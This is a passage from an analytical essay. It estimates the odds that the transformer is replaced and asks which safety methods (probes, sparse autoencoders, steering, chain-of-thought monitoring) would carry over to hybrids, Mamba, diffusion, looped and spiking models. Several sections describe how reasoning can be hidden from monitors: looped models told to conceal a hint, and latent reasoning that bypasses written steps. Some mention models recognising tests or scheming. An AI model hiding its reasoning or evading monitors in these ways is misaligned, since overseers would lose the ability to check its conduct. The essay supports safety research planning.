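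These retests cover changes inside the transformer, and the Tencent study deliberately excluded state-space models and linear attention. Their success rates therefore apply to modest improvements rather than rival paradigms. A closer reference class is the independent writer Gwern's list of more than sixty papers on replacements for standard attention. In mid-2023 he judged that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. Since then, developers have built three ideas from the list (attention to nearby tokens, sparse attention and linear attention) into open-weight models near the frontier, usually in combination.

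### Some proposal will win

A low chance for each proposal is compatible with a high chance that one of them succeeds. Suppose researchers are working on twenty serious rivals, each with a 3% chance of replacing the transformer within some period. If their fortunes are independent, the chance of at least one replacement is

$$1 - (1-0.03)^{20} \approx 46\%$$

The twenty rivals, the 3% chance for each, and the assumption that their chances are independent are only illustrative. If there is an even chance that nothing can beat the transformer during the period, and each rival otherwise has a 6% chance, the average is still 3%, but the chance of a replacement falls to 35%. If instead only one rival can win, the 3% chances add up to 60%.

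Safety researchers might confuse the chance that a particular rival replaces the transformer with the chance that any of them does. They might see a 46% chance of some successor and put a lot of effort into studying one candidate that has only a 3% chance, or correctly dismiss twenty rivals one at a time and conclude that the transformer won't be replaced.

### Nine years of transformers

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, estimates the chance of a paradigm shift from its timing, without counting proposals. It responds to the argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more.

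The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the interval between the transformer and its successor. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If *t* years have passed and more than *x* remain, that share is below *t*/(*t* + *x*), so

$$P(\text{more than } x \text{ years remain}) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 50% chance of lasting more than nine more years and a 75% chance (9/12) of lasting more than three. That leaves a 25% chance of an equally large shift within three years. The same calculation gives a 25% chance, within about five years, of a shift as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010.

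The estimate depends heavily on which event it counts from. The post's list of landmarks includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If that counted as a shift as large as the one in 2017, the formula would give a 25% chance of another within eight months. The 2017 date is reasonable for a question about architectures, but whoever chose it had already decided which advances were large.

The formula also leaves out the two earlier replacements since 1985, in vision and then in language. At a steady rate of two in 41 years, the chance of another within three years is 14%. Counting only from 2010, the same two replacements fall within 16 years, and the chance rises to 31%. The post's estimate lies between these figures, but two events are too few to narrow the range much.

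The assumption of a random moment is the weakest part, and it conflicts with another argument in the same post. According to that argument, current models still improve with scale, and frontier laboratories "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while they do. If that is right, a shift is less likely over the next three years than a rule based on age alone suggests, and more likely once scaling stalls. This doesn't weaken the post's main conclusion, because progress doesn't require a new paradigm while scaling works.

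The post argues that the growing number of researchers, soon including AI systems, should make up for the easy ideas being used up. It also predicts that a new paradigm would spread quickly, because laboratories already have the computing power to train it at full size. The transformer's adoption within about a year supports this, but mixture of experts took eight years, so fast adoption is not guaranteed. Given the steady-pace figures and the laboratories' reluctance, an estimate of about 15% within three years is easier to defend than 25%, though still too high to ignore.

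### The wager and the forecasts

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face that a transformer-like model would still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Rush explained his reasons for taking the bet in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). He was interested in S4, the state-space model that preceded Mamba, and had just reviewed five years of transformer research and concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed.

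He was already pessimistic in October 2022, saying "I think I'm going to lose this bet". Training a very large model means planning and collecting hardware years ahead, so he expected developers to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

Frankle will almost certainly win his bet with Rush. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a transformer, no leading closed model is known to be anything else, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best known hybrid, is behind them. The remaining doubt is mostly about what counts as a transformer. Rush told a user of the prediction site Manifold that a mixture-of-experts model counts if its experts are transformers. He was less sure about diffusion models built from transformer blocks, and nobody has published a rule for hybrids.

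Forecasting sites have given very different odds on this question. Metaculus, which combines people's probability estimates, put the transformer at 98% with 20 forecasters, up from 90% with 16. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the market *Is attention all you need?* stood at 64%, up from 56%.

Vague wording probably explains part of the gap, since traders there asked how hybrids and mixtures of experts would count and got only a partial answer. Another Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, reached 97%. It required a successor to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. It also had an earlier deadline, so the 97% may be partly because there was less time for a new architecture to take over.

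Small markets that take a long time to resolve can also stay wrong, because someone who is sure that a 64% price should be 98% has to tie up play money until the market resolves to earn a modest profit. The wager market is small. Metaculus's forecasters don't have to buy anything, but there are only 20 of them. The 98% figure is closer to the evidence.

Forecasts for later dates are less confident and depend more on definitions. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15%, with almost no trading. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44%, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. That market's rules count linear attention as attention, so Kimi K3 would be a transformer. If the rules classed linear attention as recurrence, a future model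 much like K3 would not count as one.

Experts have also been too sure in the other direction. Fichtl and colleagues checked the public chatbot leaderboards on July 25, 2025, and found no model in the top ten known to use an alternative to full attention. MiniMax's hybrid appeared once in a top twenty. They concluded that alternatives "will not compete in the frontier for the foreseeable future", though they thought frontier models might start to include hybrid elements. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for the leader.

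People who build frontier models are still looking for a better architecture. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that an undiscovered architecture will bring as large a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Two former leaders of model development at OpenAI and Google have set out to build a next-generation architecture, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports. These reports don't show when a successor will arrive, and a company seeking investment has reasons to sound hopeful. But they suggest that laboratories are less complacent than Rush expected.

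### Whether hardware chose the winners

Hooker's hardware lottery argument is the most serious objection to treating the count as a measure of merit. If the winning ideas won because they suited GPUs, the losing ideas may have been just as good.

Hardware explains why some successful ideas were delayed better than it explains why others failed. Deep convolutional networks had to wait for GPUs, and mixture of experts spread only after its inventors redesigned it for large batches. But hardware is a good explanation for only a few of the eleven proposals in the bottom half of the outcome classes. Capsule networks ran badly on GPUs, but their routing also failed in accuracy tests where the hardware made no difference. Cellular and spiking networks had chips designed for them. Reservoirs are limited by the size of their state, which faster chips would not fix.

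The lottery may have a larger effect on ideas that never got far enough to enter the table, which nobody can count. Rush also described a feedback loop in which chip makers build for transformers because transformers work, and this makes every alternative harder to explore. If this is happening, a count that begins in 1985 overstates the chances of a radical rival today.

A laboratory can overcome some of this disadvantage by writing its own software. Moonshot wrote a hand-tuned GPU program for Kimi K3's linear attention. Its announcement of the model's open release, *Kimi K3开放日*, reports that the program processes prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as an existing open implementation. This works because linear attention still consists mostly of matrix multiplication. An idea that needs scattered memory access or irregular signals would need new chips, which take longer to build and cost far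 more than software. Hardware therefore favours close relatives of the transformer, which is consistent with the higher success rate of proposals that kept ordinary backpropagation.

### When computers search for architectures

The count also comes from a period when people came up with the proposals. Automated search could produce far more of them, which should mean more winners, but the early results were discouraging. The Evolved Transformer, found by a search that started with the ordinary transformer and repeatedly kept the best variants, did poorly in the 2021 retest. It also lost its small early lead as models grew in Tay and colleagues' experiments.

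More recent searches have produced useful systems. Fichtl and colleagues describe STAR, which represents attention, convolution and recurrence as members of one mathematical family and then evolves combinations of them. Users can set targets such as accuracy, memory use and speed on a particular device. Liquid AI's LFM2 came from this search, with slight changes. According to Dubach, Google's AI system AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's computation by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. That saving is valuable, but it makes the existing architecture faster rather than replacing it.

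More candidates help only if enough of them are good. A hundred proposals with a 3% chance each would give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the search produces weaker ideas, with a 0.5% chance each, a hundred of them would give a 39% chance, which is less than the 46% chance from twenty proposals at 3% each.

Testing new architectures may limit progress more than inventing them. A search has to judge thousands of candidates on small models, where the ranking is unreliable. In the Tencent study, the promising changes ranked differently at 1.2 and 3 billion weights, and Attention Residuals looked useless at both sizes. A search that selects on small models will tend to find architectures that are good at small scale, as happened with the Evolved Transformer. Labs with enough computing power to test many candidates on large models could avoid this, but outsiders would probably not hear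 about the results until a finished model appeared.

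## Which safety methods carry over to a different architecture

Some safety research would lose value if laboratories replaced the transformer or kept mixing it with other kinds of layers. A method's carry-over, the share of its value that remains when the architecture changes, depends mostly on what the method needs from a model.

| What the method needs | Main methods | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
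| Inputs and outputs | Behavioural evaluations, limits on what a model can access | The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for any test written as a conversation |
| A model that further training can change | Fine-tuning, deliberately misaligned models | An optical reservoir, apart from its output weights |
| Internal activity that people can decode | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering | A pure state-space model, for tools that target attention |
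| Reasoning in words | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Any model that reasons only in its internal states |

Behavioural evaluations give a model tasks and score its answers, for example by checking whether it will help with a dangerous request. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on chosen examples. Developers use it to teach models to refuse such requests, and researchers use it to create "model organisms", models trained to misbehave so that researchers can test whether their methods detect the misbehaviour.

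Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering work on activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often match concepts people recognise. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and looks for signs of misbehaviour.

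### The argument for high carry-over

Some alignment researchers expect most work on today's language models to stay useful even if the first AI capable of taking over is a different kind of system. They assume that this system will be at least as capable as current models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers will be able to train it to do specific things.

Under those assumptions, behavioural evaluations and the software for running them would work unchanged. Researchers could also repeat most model-organism experiments on the new system, since a good experimental design is useful even if the original results don't hold. Sparse autoencoders should work too, because a general model needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, whatever its architecture. And if models that learn about the same world form similar representations, the features of today's models could help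 researchers interpret the new system's. Today's models will probably also help to build, test and monitor their successors, so it matters that they are trustworthy even if none of the methods transfer.

The same researchers concede several weaknesses. Chain-of-thought monitoring fails if the reasoning isn't visible. A different kind of model may generalise differently, so a questionnaire that identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about the successor. Misbehaviour that researchers train into a model organism might resemble naturally arising misbehaviour less closely than it does now. The successor might be better at recognising tests. More helpful language models would also speed up work on the successor's capabilities.

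The worry about generalisation applies even to the methods that are easiest to transfer. An evaluation can run without errors on a new model and still produce a score that nobody knows how to interpret. The transfer experiments so far provide little evidence on this, because they mostly test methods that use a model's internals.

### Facts, probes and steering in Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one matrix in a transformer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. ROME's overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edit works, how often it survives rephrasing, and how often related facts stay as they were. On GPT-2 XL these were 100, 96.4 and 75.4, which gives

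$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{96.4}+\frac{1}{75.4}} \approx 89.2$$

Two years later, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated this kind of work on a state-space model with 2.8 billion weights. They compared it with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. To find where Mamba retrieves a fact, they ran it on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then on the same prompt with Pelé's name. They copied one activation vector from the first run into the second and measured how much of the original answer came back:

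$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.5 after copying, the effect is 0.5. Over 400 facts, the large effects were at the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the later layers, as in GPT models.

ROME worked on Mamba when applied to a range of early and middle layers. Mamba has no separate feed-forward step, which is where ROME edits a transformer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried three other matrices. The matrix that produces each block's output worked best. They also tested whether a simple linear formula could replace the model's computation for a given relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. The formula got more than half the facts right for 10 of 26 relations in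 Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

A fourth method only partly transferred. In a transformer, researchers can block attention from one chosen token to another and see whether the answer changes. Mamba blends earlier tokens into a running state, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could block a token's information from all later tokens at once, but not from just one. This was too imprecise to show what the last token contributes.

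Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran a test closer to a safety problem. They fine-tuned Mamba and a similar-sized transformer, BTLM, on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard questions with Bob. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, and a logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. The difference-based version of a detector for unusual activity did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.82 against 0.85 on the transformer. These scores are averages, and results varied a lot between tasks. On two of the arithmetic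 tasks, the probes did no better than chance on either model.

Steering had smaller effects. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer, and it hardly affected refusal or flattery in either. A method that already works poorly on transformers can't do much worse on another architecture, so similar results on the two can make it seem to carry over better than it does.

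### Tools for hybrids and text diffusion models

Hybrids such as Kimi K3 matter more for safety than pure Mamba models because they are near the frontier. Most of a hybrid has the same form as a transformer, including the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so ordinary probes and autoencoders should work on those parts. This is an inference, and it does not cover the tables where linear-attention layers store information about earlier text.

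*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces a sparse autoencoder for Gated DeltaNet's tables. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains vectors, but each token in Gated DeltaNet writes a matrix, so Young made each dictionary entry the outer product of two vectors of 128 numbers. Each entry therefore takes 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 in a full 128 × 128 table.

To test the entries, Young replaced what a token had written with the matching dictionary entry. On a Qwen3.5 hybrid with 0.8 billion weights, this kept the final predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. On a small Mamba-2 model, the figure was 88.1%. However, deletion is a weak baseline, and the same method did no better than chance on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights, which is about 1/700 the size of Kimi K3.

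Interpretability can become harder even when laboratories keep the transformer and change only some of its components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that copying an activation into one layer of a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts later layers select. The measured effect then combines the activation's own influence with the change of route. The number of possible routes also makes it harder to trace which parts of the model produce a behaviour. With 2 of 8 experts active, one layer has 28 possible pairs, and ten layers have about 300 trillion combinations.

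Safety methods need more adaptation for text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage over many rounds. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on ordinary language models of similar size. For the diffusion models, they had to decide whether to collect activations from masked or visible words, and which positions to steer in each round. Their steering score combines how strongly the intended concept appears with how fluent the text remains. Dream scored higher than its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B, at five of the six layers they tested, with 0.38 against −0.02 at the deepest. Qwen2.5 scored higher at one middle layer, with 0.14 against 0.11.

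DLM-Scope steered in every round, but Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that different properties of a text form at different times. In one small diffusion model, the topic was half formed after 2% of the process and the sentiment only after 23%. Dream settled everything in the last quarter of the process. Steering mainly in the rounds when a property forms gave a better balance of control and text quality than steering constantly.

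Their analysis also shows how much timing can matter. Let *s* be how far a push of fixed size in a given round moves the property, *c* how much it disturbs the text, and *r* the ratio *s*/*c*. With the same total disturbance, the best schedule moves the property further than a constant one by a factor of

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\overline{r^2}}}{\overline{r}}$$

The bars denote averages over all rounds, weighted by *c*. If a property forms evenly over a tenth of the rounds and every round is equally easy to disturb, ρ is √10, or about 3.2. Copying the method from ordinary language models without changing the schedule would lose most of its strength.

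### Do different models learn the same features?

If different architectures learned the same features, much of the work of labelling them would carry over. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a Pythia model with 160 million, and ran both models on a million tokens. They matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own, and the average correlation was 0.74.

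The score of 0.74 between architectures is only slightly below the 0.76 from matching Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different random start. Matching two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Of the 0.26 missing from a perfect match, the autoencoder method therefore accounts for about 0.19, a different training run for 0.05 and the change of architecture for only 0.02. However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. More complex features, which probably include the concepts safety researchers care about, matched less well.

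Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a more dramatic figure, that 99.98% of Mamba's features "align" with a Pythia feature. This is weak evidence. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which either is, and set the cut-off for alignment at 0.35 after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, if two features are active equally often, each is active on only 58% of the tokens where the other is. The study also has no baseline for how well the best of 32,768 candidates would match by chance.

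Results from text diffusion suggest that the directions of a model's features depend more on its training objective than on its architecture. Zhou and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and data but different training objectives, and found that their features pointed in almost unrelated directions (average similarity 0.08). One of these models had a similarity of 0.23 to Dream, which has a different architecture and is 56 times larger but was trained on a related objective. Comparing directions across models requires matching their coordinates first, which may account for some of the gap.

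Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest why the training objective might matter. A model that predicts text from left to right cannot recognise a name until its last token, so retrieving facts there is useful whatever kind of layers the model has. If they are right, safety methods should carry over well to hybrids trained to predict the next token and less well to text diffusion models, even those built from transformer layers. The feature comparisons fit this, but they cover small models and mostly simple features.

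### When the reasoning is not in words

Chain-of-thought monitoring should carry over almost completely to a hybrid like Kimi K3, which still writes out its reasoning. The risk comes from architectures that do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that models reasoning in internal states might not need to put any thoughts into words. It also lists threats that don't require a new architecture, such as training that rewards a model, directly or indirectly, for how its reasoning looks.

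Looped models are one candidate. Like the Universal Transformer, they run the same layers several times for each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less informative. They gave models questions with and without a hint and asked a second model to judge whether the reasoning revealed that the hint was used. The score compares how often the judge noticed with how often the hint must have mattered:

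$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of correct hinted answers flagged}}{(p_{\text{hint}}-p_{\text{no hint}})/p_{\text{hint}}},\ 1\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of correct answers. If a hint raises *p* from 25% to 100%, at least 75% of the correct answers depended on the hint. If a judge flags 60% of the correct answers, the score is 0.8.

When the researchers told a model with 1.4 billion weights to conceal the hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The other five tasks showed no similar decline, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. So extra loops can hide reasoning, but how much they hide doesn't depend on the architecture alone.

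A safety method can already lose value at the frontier without any visible change of paradigm. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some outsiders suspect that the model uses loops, though a more capable model may simply need to write down less. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right, but under either one chain-of-thought monitoring becomes less useful.

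Monitors might be able to read the hidden steps instead. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that on a mathematics task, researchers can decode hidden steps by translating them into the nearest words. But Coconut, an early model that reasons in hidden steps, could solve a set of logic puzzles without them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that interfering with Coconut's hidden steps barely changed its answers, whereas interfering with written steps did. In such cases, decoding the hidden steps would reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

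Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, are more optimistic. They trained versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model to reason in words, in hidden states or not at all, and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. A probe on the activations of the answer itself was the most consistently good monitor for every version. The kind of task and the access to the model's internals affected detection more than whether the model reasoned in words. This suggests that probes could replace some chain-of-thought monitoring. However, the probes were less reliable on question-answering data unlike their training data, and a planted hint in a small model is far easier to detect than a plan.

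Text diffusion models are an intermediate case. They produce words, but they can settle on an answer before filling in the reasoning that precedes it on the page, so their written steps may be weaker evidence of how they reached the answer. This is an inference from how they generate text, and monitoring experiments would have to confirm it.

### What would change for the older rivals

The transfer experiments above cover only recent relatives of the transformer. For spiking networks, reservoirs and hypervectors, we can only infer from how they compute which safety methods would carry over.

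Among these architectures, safety methods should carry over most easily to a spiking model converted from a transformer. On a GPU, SpikingBrain's spikes run as ordinary integers, so its activations are only more coarsely rounded. Probes and autoencoders would work on them but would probably need retraining, because the conversion also replaced attention layers and trained the model further. Steering should also work despite the rounding. Adding 0.5 to a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a total input of 2.4 leaves it firing twice, but if the inputs of many neurons are spread evenly between thresholds, adding 0.1 to each gives about one in ten an extra spike, so the average shift is still 0.1. On a neuromorphic chip, researchers would also have to record spikes from many separate cores, which would use up some of the energy the chip saves.

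A reservoir is simpler in one way, because training changes only the output weights. A probe, like the trained output, is a regression on the reservoir's state, and fitting one takes very little computation. Editing a fact would mean changing a single matrix. The effect of steering would fade, however, so a researcher would have to keep repeating it. In the two-neuron example, where each neuron keeps half the size of its previous activity, a push shrinks to 3% after five steps. A sparse autoencoder would probably be less useful than on a transformer, since the reservoir's activity is a random mixture of past inputs rather than learned concepts. No probe could recover information that the state has already lost.

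Hypervectors could make probes unnecessary, at least where an engineer has assigned the meanings. A researcher can query a record for a name, and could change the name by subtracting one bound pair from the unrounded sum and adding another. Once backpropagation adjusts the vectors, as in Dejonghe and Leroux's classifier, they no longer have assigned meanings and researchers would need probes again. Researchers would also need probes for the image network in Hersche and colleagues' hybrid. The hybrid's reasoning stage is easy to inspect, but if the network mistakes a circle for a square, that stage will correctly apply its algebra to the wrong shape.

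## How to divide safety research across architectures

Suppose a safety researcher has one year to spend and can study either mainstream models or one particular rival. Let *p* be the chance that this rival replaces the mainstream in time to matter, and *c* the carry-over of today's methods. A year of work on mainstream models counts as 1 if the mainstream stays and as *c* if the rival takes over, so its expected value is

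$$(1-p) + pc$$

A year spent on the rival is worth nothing if the mainstream stays. If the rival takes over, the year is worth *k*, which measures how much more a neglected field gains from a year of work than a crowded one. The expected value is then *pk*, and the rival is the better choice when

$$k > \frac{(1-p)+pc}{p} = \frac{1}{p} - 1 + c$$

With a carry-over of 0.5 and a 5% chance for the rival, a year of research on the mainstream is worth 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, and a year on the rival is worth 0.05*k*. The year on the rival is therefore worth more only if *k* exceeds 19.5.

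Now suppose the chance of a replacement is 25%, split evenly among ten rivals. Mainstream work is worth 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, and work on any one rival is worth only 0.025*k*, so *k* has to exceed 35 for work on that rival to be worth more. If everyone knew which rival would replace the mainstream if any did, *k* would only have to exceed 3.5.

| Chance of a replacement | Smallest *k*, carry-over 0 | Carry-over 0.5 | Carry-over 1 |
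|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one rival | 19 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 10%, one rival | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 25%, one known rival | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 25%, ten equally likely rivals | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 15%, ten equally likely rivals | 57 | 62 | 67 |

The 10% row uses the historical count's rough estimate for a single new proposal, and the 15% row uses its rough estimate for any replacement within three years. Carry-over barely changes the threshold, because most of the value of mainstream work comes from the case where the mainstream is not replaced. The thin evidence on which methods transfer therefore matters less here than the uncertainty about *p* and *k*.

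### How neglected the rivals are

Arb Research's field-wide *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the best public figures for estimating *k*. The numbers are rough because Arb's staff spent only about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and also funds several of the areas it covers.

| Research area | Full-time staff | Funders listed |
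|---|---|---|
| Further training of language models | More than 500 | Most of the industry |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, universities |
| Steering activations | 20–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Natural abstractions (which concepts different minds would share) | 1–10 | None |
| High-Actuation Spaces (goals described independently of hardware) | 1–10 | None |
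| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | Coefficient Giving, UK AI Security Institute and two others |
| Safety of brain-like AI | 1–5 | Astera Institute |

How these headcounts translate into *k* depends on how fast returns diminish. If progress grows with the logarithm of staff, so that every doubling adds the same amount, one more person adds 100 times as much in a field of five as in a field of 500. If progress grows with the square root of staff, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much, one more person adds only 10 times as much in the smaller field.

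At the same odds, the number of researchers who should switch depends heavily on which curve is used. For a rival with a 5% chance, researchers should keep switching until *k* falls to 19.5. That happens at about 26 people (500/19.5) with logarithmic returns, but at between one and two people (500/19.5²) with square-root returns.

Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth, but two things suggest that the logarithmic one overstates the value of work on rivals. Many of the 500 are improving commercial products as much as reducing severe risks, so their field is less crowded than it looks. And the first few people to study systems that don't exist yet have nothing to experiment on.

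### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that work on a rival is useless if the rival fails. If the work instead keeps a tenth of its value, a year spent on a rival with a 5% chance of success is worth (0.05 + 0.095)*k*, and the threshold drops from 19.5 to 6.7.

Treating a rival as a fixed design causes an error in the opposite direction. Someone who specialised in linear attention in 2020 would have studied a cruder version than the one in today's hybrids. If only half of the early work applies to the version that wins, the threshold doubles to 39.

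The model also treats every future as equally dangerous. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects such systems to be much more prone to scheming than language models. If mistakes matter twice as much in a future where the rival succeeds, the threshold for a 5% rival falls to 10. But studying a rival can help to build it. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he therefore keeps some of his ideas about what powerful AI requires to himself and asks AI researchers not to publish theirs.

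Finally, the model leaves out timing, which matters because researchers can change subject later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the good that work can do if the scenario comes true. It applies this distinction to early and late arrival dates for advanced AI, but the distinction also works for architectures. A rival that is at least twenty years away may have a high *p* and still be a poor subject this year, since researchers can study it later with better information.

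### Work that assumes no architecture

Some work has about the same value, *g*, whichever architecture wins. It beats work tied to the mainstream when

$$g > 1 - P(1-c)$$

where *P* is the chance of any replacement. At 25% and a carry-over of 0.5, *g* has to exceed 0.875. So research that assumes no architecture has to be nearly as productive as research on the models people actually use, even for someone who thinks a replacement fairly likely.

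Some practical safety work can probably carry over to other architectures. Limiting what an AI system can access, or having a trusted model check its actions, depends mostly on the system being a program that runs on a computer. Google DeepMind's research on using AI to help people judge other AI systems' actions needs a system that learns from feedback, but not necessarily a transformer. Researchers can still test all of these methods on current models.

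Theoretical work is harder to place. High-Actuation Spaces starts from the possibility that later AI will run on different hardware, perhaps neuromorphic chips, where probes and steering won't transfer. It aims to describe a system's goals without referring to its hardware. If it succeeds, *g* could be far above 1. But theoretical agendas have so far produced few methods that anyone can apply to a model, which makes *g* close to impossible to estimate.

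Governance depends on architecture more than it seems to. Rules that track giant data centres are based on the assumption that dangerous AI needs them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming GPU, in which case tens of thousands of people or groups could train one. He thinks knowing where the big data centres are would then help only marginally. He bases the guess on his reading of neuroscience, and no working system supports it. But even a much smaller saving in computation than he guesses, say a thousandfold, would undermine most limits based on the size of training runs.

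### Repeating known methods on newcomers

A small team could repeat the standard experiments whenever a serious newcomer appears, as the groups that tested fact editing and probes on Mamba did, instead of founding a research programme on each rival. If the tests and resulting fixes raise carry-over (*c* in the model) from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a replacement is 25%, each year of mainstream work is worth 0.925 instead of 0.875. In a field of 500 people, that gain would justify moving up to 27 of them to retesting.

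The jump from 0.5 to 0.7 is an assumption. The low cost is more certain, because the experimental designs already exist and coding agents can do much of the adaptation. The ten-rival case was so unfavourable because the team had to guess which architecture would win, which it doesn't have to do here.

Retesting works only on models that exist and whose weights researchers can get, so they could not retest a closed laboratory's new design. It is also unclear what the scores would mean on a much more capable model.

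### Waiting for a sign

Researchers could also ignore rivals until one looks likely to win. If an early sign raises a rival's chance from 5% to 25%, the threshold falls from 19.5 to 3.5, and a large move becomes sensible. Such a sign has to be about 6.3 times as common among winners as among losers, because it has to raise the odds from 1:19 to 1:3. If the sign is improvement with scale, and every winner shows it, then no more than about one loser in six can show it.

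Signs can also mislead in the discouraging direction, as the 2022 scaling study did about linear attention.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, explicitly defers work on risks that depend on capabilities not yet in sight, on the grounds that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the capabilities will arise. This relies on the plan's assumption that steady increases in computation and research won't produce large, sudden jumps in capability.

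Whether safety researchers can wait for a convincing result before studying an architecture depends on how long it then takes to reach frontier use. Convolutional networks and transformers took a year or two, and mixture of experts took about eight. Astral Codex Ten predicts a shorter delay now, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which laboratories have already done. If scaling stalls, the blog predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have.

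In the best recent case, Moonshot published its matched test of a 48-billion-weight hybrid in October 2025 and released Kimi K3, which is almost sixty times larger, nine months later. Larger training runs should also speed up the adoption of designs that offer modest savings. However, Moonshot was scaling up its own design and could use ordinary GPUs, whereas a spiking network would still have to wait for suitable chips.

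Nine months is probably enough to repeat existing methods on a new kind of layer, because the first studies of Mamba's internals appeared within about a year of the model. It is probably too short to invent new methods, as the sparse autoencoder for Gated DeltaNet's tables appeared only in 2026 and is still unreliable. Outsiders who don't hear about the first test will have even less time.

### The case for concentrating on language models

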